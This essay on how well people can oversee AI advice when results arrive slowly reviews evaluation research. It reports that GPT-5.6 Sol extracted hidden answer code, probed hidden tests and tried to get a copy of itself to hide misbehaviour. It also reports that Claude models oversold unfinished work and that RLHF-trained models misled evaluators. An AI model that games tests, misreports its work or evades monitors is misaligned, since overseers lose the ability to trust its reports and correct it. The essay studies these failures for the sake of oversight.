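Overseers need to know what happens when people act on an AI system's advice, which forecasting contests don't test. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could message an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the rest received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. It helped owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly.

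One possible explanation is that the stronger owners were better at choosing which suggestions to follow. If so, the value of the advice depended on the recipient's own judgement, and a ministry that wants an adviser because its judgement is weak might benefit less. The trial also shows that feedback on strategy doesn't have to take ten years, since a market stall's takings respond within weeks.

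*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) found a similar split by task in an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and graders rated their work much higher. On a business problem designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, even though GPT-4 had no lead over them there. Both studies used a model from 2023, so they are out of date as measures of what AI can do. They are still useful as evidence of how people treat confident advice, which may not have changed as fast.

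In research, the contrast depends on whether the result can be scored numerically. In the study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents far outdid two researchers, and the agents could see their score after every attempt. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that AI agents beat human ideas on alignment problems that could be graded with a metric.

Agents have done worse at open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Two case studies can't show how often this happens, and authors may be hard to please about their own questions. But the pattern is what Wei and Karpathy would predict, since the agents managed the engineering, which either runs or fails, and fell short on the work that takes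 judgement about what is worth finding out.

Some parts of research also get feedback much faster than others. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected to their treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later completed. Mathematicians could check the proof once it existed, but nobody could have checked Hamilton's choice of programme when he made it. AI might therefore gain a large lead in proving theorems while remaining ordinary at choosing which ones to pursue, and anyone who measured only the proofs would wrongly conclude that it was ahead in mathematics as a whole.

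Epoch AI suggests measuring hard-to-grade work by entering AI systems into contests where people already judge one another. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges smoothly graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Law reviews, short-story prizes and conference awards could do the same. The results would show whether AI can satisfy expert judges, which is nearly the same as doing good work in fields where the judges are reliable. In strategy, where judges are less reliable, the results would mostly measure skill at satisfying them.

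### A lead that nobody can observe

An AI system has a real lead in strategy if following its advice would bring better results than following its overseers' own judgement. Such a lead can exist without anyone being able to show it. In chess, the better player can show it by winning. In a ministry, a system with a real lead and one that merely writes persuasively might produce equally impressive memos, and the evidence to tell them apart would arrive after both systems had gone out of use.

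If AI has a real lead in fields where feedback is slow, the damage from failed oversight includes good advice that officials reject, but if the lead is only apparent, the damage comes from advice they accept. The simplest version of the lead view, that oversight fails first where AI is strongest, doesn't cover the second case, because the system is ahead only at something else, such as research, speed or knowing what readers like.

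The evidence so far supports an AI lead over ordinary officials in short-range forecasting, but there is little evidence about longer-range forecasting. The Kenyan trial suggests that a lead on paper may not produce better results in practice. Even so, Mantic already supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its sector will develop, and it has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Its customers can check its short-range forecasts, but they will have to decide how far to trust its longer-range ones based on those results.

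Alexander has described facing that decision. He asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One estimated 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement had just committed its money and energy to bringing about such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be good at. He had some grounds for this, since AI specialists have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI before. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems the first time they challenged his worldview. His decision could reflect a real weakness in the systems or his own reluctance to change his mind, and waiting may not help him tell which, because if the two countries never sign, forecasts of 1% and 10% will both look right.

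## Where overseers have been misled so far

Alexander may never find out whether he was right to reject those forecasts. Overseers in software and mathematics can usually find out whether their judgments were right, and in 2026 they learned several times that a score had misled them. Fewer cases are known from work that is harder to check, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### When the answer key fails

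In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

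| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. If it counts cheating as failure, it may mark down tasks that the model could have solved honestly, while any cheating it missed still counts as success. Leaving the cheating out removes all the data on several long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. So even in software, where tests run in minutes, the overseers relied partly on judgement. OpenAI's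 legal and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

An answer key can also be wrong from the start. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by experts, and a program checks each model's answer against the stored one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. In the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, which may be why the first vetting missed so many errors.

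Coding tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects, graded by hidden tests. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. It later re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). One test, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which it began to suspect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible.

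OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. A model can pass a broken task by guessing what the tests require, by remembering or copying the original fix, or because the tests check too little. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

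In each case the answer key failed, but people could discover the failure independently by reworking a problem, running the code, or asking engineers whether the task description implied what the tests required. Even so, OpenAI took about eighteen months to reject SWE-bench Verified. Under the simple model, outcomes in fast domains are nearly always right and a stronger AI system can't affect them. Both assumptions now look too optimistic, since people wrote faulty tests and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the testing software.

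These cases only partly support the view that oversight fails where AI is strongest. The cheating fits it fairly well, because a weaker model would probably have found fewer loopholes. But the wrong answers in FrontierMath were people's mistakes, and stronger AI helped to find them. OpenAI says such flaws have recently become easier to detect because models can now inspect tasks, tests and attempted solutions in depth. But its AI-assisted review flagged fewer of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks than experienced engineers did, 27.4% compared with 34.1%. The biggest difference was in tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers noticed more than twice as often.

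OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept bad ones. METR's maintainers had already shown that passing the tests did not guarantee good work.

### Work that looks better than it is

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes Ryan Greenblatt's experience of using AI on harder-to-check work. He thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check. He reports that they oversell results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have stopped early. He had the most trouble on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily grade.

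In one programming task, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask whether it had made the change before it said that it hadn't.

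In another case, he had AI systems build a set of multi-step reasoning questions, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately. A direct question was enough here, which is hopeful for oversight, but an overseer has to know there is something to ask about.

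Greenblatt also used separate copies of the AI as reviewers. They gave a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When an AI doing the work launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a less critical review. The reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is the bias term of the simple model, so adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help much. Greenblatt's combination of prompts and checks, which he had to tailor to the problem himself, fixed about 80% of one part of the problem and about half of another.

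Greenblatt doesn't think the models were trying to sabotage his work. He suspects that developers' training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked complete, and that the habit carried over. The slow-feedback view relies on the same mechanism, but Greenblatt's tasks were hard to check because checking took a lot of skilled effort, and he could often find out within days how badly things had gone. On conceptual and writing tasks, where programs can't help with checking, he found that the models barely seemed to try.

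Greenblatt expects much of this to improve. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Those estimates are for work about as hard to check, and as close to the limits of AI, as his own. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, programs can't verify the answer and checking is almost as hard as doing the work. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem in software and in their own research, where they need reliable help, but much weaker reasons to fix it in conceptual work. If he is right, the faults that users can see will shrink first.

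This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. He often let the models run unsupervised for long periods on tasks at the edge of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see much less of this. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is also less capable on loosely specified tasks. In many of his examples, he couldn't tell whether a model was misrepresenting its work or simply wasn't good enough to notice what was wrong with it.

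One person who replied to the post thought lack of ability might be the more serious problem. People notice when an AI system is careless, even on easy tasks, so they know to be suspicious. A system that tried hard but wasn't good enough at alignment research would produce solutions that looked right to its users and to itself, and nothing in its behaviour would make anyone suspicious. The same could be true of a sincere but mediocre strategy adviser.

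The best evidence since then comes from METR's evaluation of another company's model two months later. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This suggests that the problem wasn't limited to Anthropic's models. But METR tested only software tasks, so its results don't show whether the appearance of AI work is improving faster than its quality on the kind of work where Greenblatt expects the problem to last. His predictions can be checked in April 2027.

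### Experiments on evaluators

Experimenters who know the right answers can measure how wrong an evaluator is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* takes this approach, comparing how evaluators with limited time judged small models before and after the models were trained on human approval or a stand-in for it. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

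| What the training rewarded | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Answers that careful readers would accept | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs that pass the two easiest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the second row, evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. They tried as hard as before, using their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. They were also paid more for correct verdicts. The trained question-answering models had become better at inventing evidence and at defending a wrong answer consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to read, so they relied on simple tests of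 their own, which the wrong programs often passed.

However, the experiment may not show what ordinary training does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and very easy to game, may explain much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators really did misjudge those answers, but the table may show the effects of badly built training, so its percentages are not a sound basis for predicting how today's systems affect their overseers.

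Other experiments give some independent support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers got the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. Misleading language also increased on a test of political neutrality, with vague "weasel words" up by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4% each. These increases are modest, and they measure language rather than false beliefs, but political questions are closer to policy advice than programming puzzles are. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues measured what happened to people, and there too training on immediate ratings produced a misleading chatbot.

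AI evaluators can fail in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on reasoning problems by rewarding it according to an AI evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. The model became more accurate at first, but with further training its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

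This result may not carry over to a ministry. A ministry could perhaps find outcomes for one recommendation in a hundred, but the outcomes of a ten-year plan would not be available during training, as the correct answers were here. The researchers also noticed the collapse only because they could measure accuracy. Judging by the reward alone, they would have thought the model was still improving.

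### When AI argues better than people

In the experiments on evaluators, the AI misled people as a by-product of training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instead told AI systems to persuade people and compared them with skilled human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

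AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics, been paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, where people could donate real money to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7.

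The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. People could hardly tell them apart, as the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they thought their partner had made things up (1 would be a perfect match).

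Unlike these volunteers, an official who reviews advice expects to check what she reads, and she may know the subject well. But knowledge helped only a little in the experiment. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An AI adviser might also not be instructed to persuade her, although training on approval could give it a similar skill. The results suggest limiting the length of the advice as an easy precaution. That would remove most of the AI's advantage in volume, but a short memo can still be wrong, and the coached debaters moved people by almost 10 points with short messages.

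Persuasive AI advice does the most damage where overseers don't see the results. If an AI system persuades a software maintainer to accept a broken patch, the program eventually crashes, and she learns to discount the system's assurances. If it persuades a minister to adopt a bad subsidy, she may never learn that the subsidy was bad, so she has no reason to trust the system less. Persuasiveness is useful when the advice is good, but overseers who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones will be persuaded by both, and they need to see the results to find out which they have accepted.

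Persuasion also fades, but the decisions it leads to remain. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A minister's enthusiasm for a subsidy might fade just as fast, but by then she would already have signed the contracts.

### The failures that nobody finds

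The clearest cases of misled overseers so far come from code and mathematics, where people find out soonest whether an answer is right. We would expect this whether oversight fails first where feedback is slowest or where AI is strongest, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | If slow feedback matters more | If AI's lead matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work approved in software | 100 cases | 300 cases |
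| Share that people later discover | 60% | 60% |
| Bad work approved in strategy | 300 cases | 100 cases |
| Share that people later discover | 1% | 10% |
| Known cases | 60 in software, 3 in strategy | 180 in software, 10 in strategy |

In both columns, about 95% of the known cases come from software. Someone who knew what share of failures is discovered in each field could estimate the actual totals, but nobody knows that share for strategy. Counting known failures therefore can't show which view is right, however many are found.

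The same problem affects comparisons over time. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because a company that notices cheating would probably notice something worse. If a future model appears to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to evade detection. A drop in known failures is good news only if people are still as likely to catch the failures that occur. METR thinks outsiders can't establish that by testing a model before its release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

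Greenblatt's account only partly avoids the bias. It covers work that is harder to check than a benchmark, but he found the problems because he eventually checked. An account like his couldn't include policy advice that looked excellent and was never checked.

Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing approved work at random and reviewing it with the same effort in each field, instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Reviewers would still miss more errors in strategy, but two teams working separately could estimate how many. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 20 errors in a set of memos, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 errors, or 60%, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total. That makes about 50 errors,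 of which the two teams found 38.

This method works only if the teams' mistakes are independent. If the memos contain another 50 errors that neither team would recognise, the estimate will still be 50 when the true total is 100. Experts are most likely to share such blind spots in strategy, so the method would probably underestimate failures there, though it would still be better than assuming there are none.

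Researchers could use Leike's method of planting flaws to measure directly how often overseers find mistakes, by putting the same kinds of mistake, such as a wrong figure or a missing cost, into both software plans and policy memos. This would still miss strategic errors that nobody yet recognises.

Researchers could test oversight of strategic advice on old decisions, which would avoid a ten-year wait for results. They could remove the names and dates from the records of a little-known subsidy programme of the 1990s, ask overseers to judge competing advice about it, and compare their verdicts with what happened. The overseers and any AI system that helped them would have to be unfamiliar with the case, and the results would usually cover only the option that the government chose.
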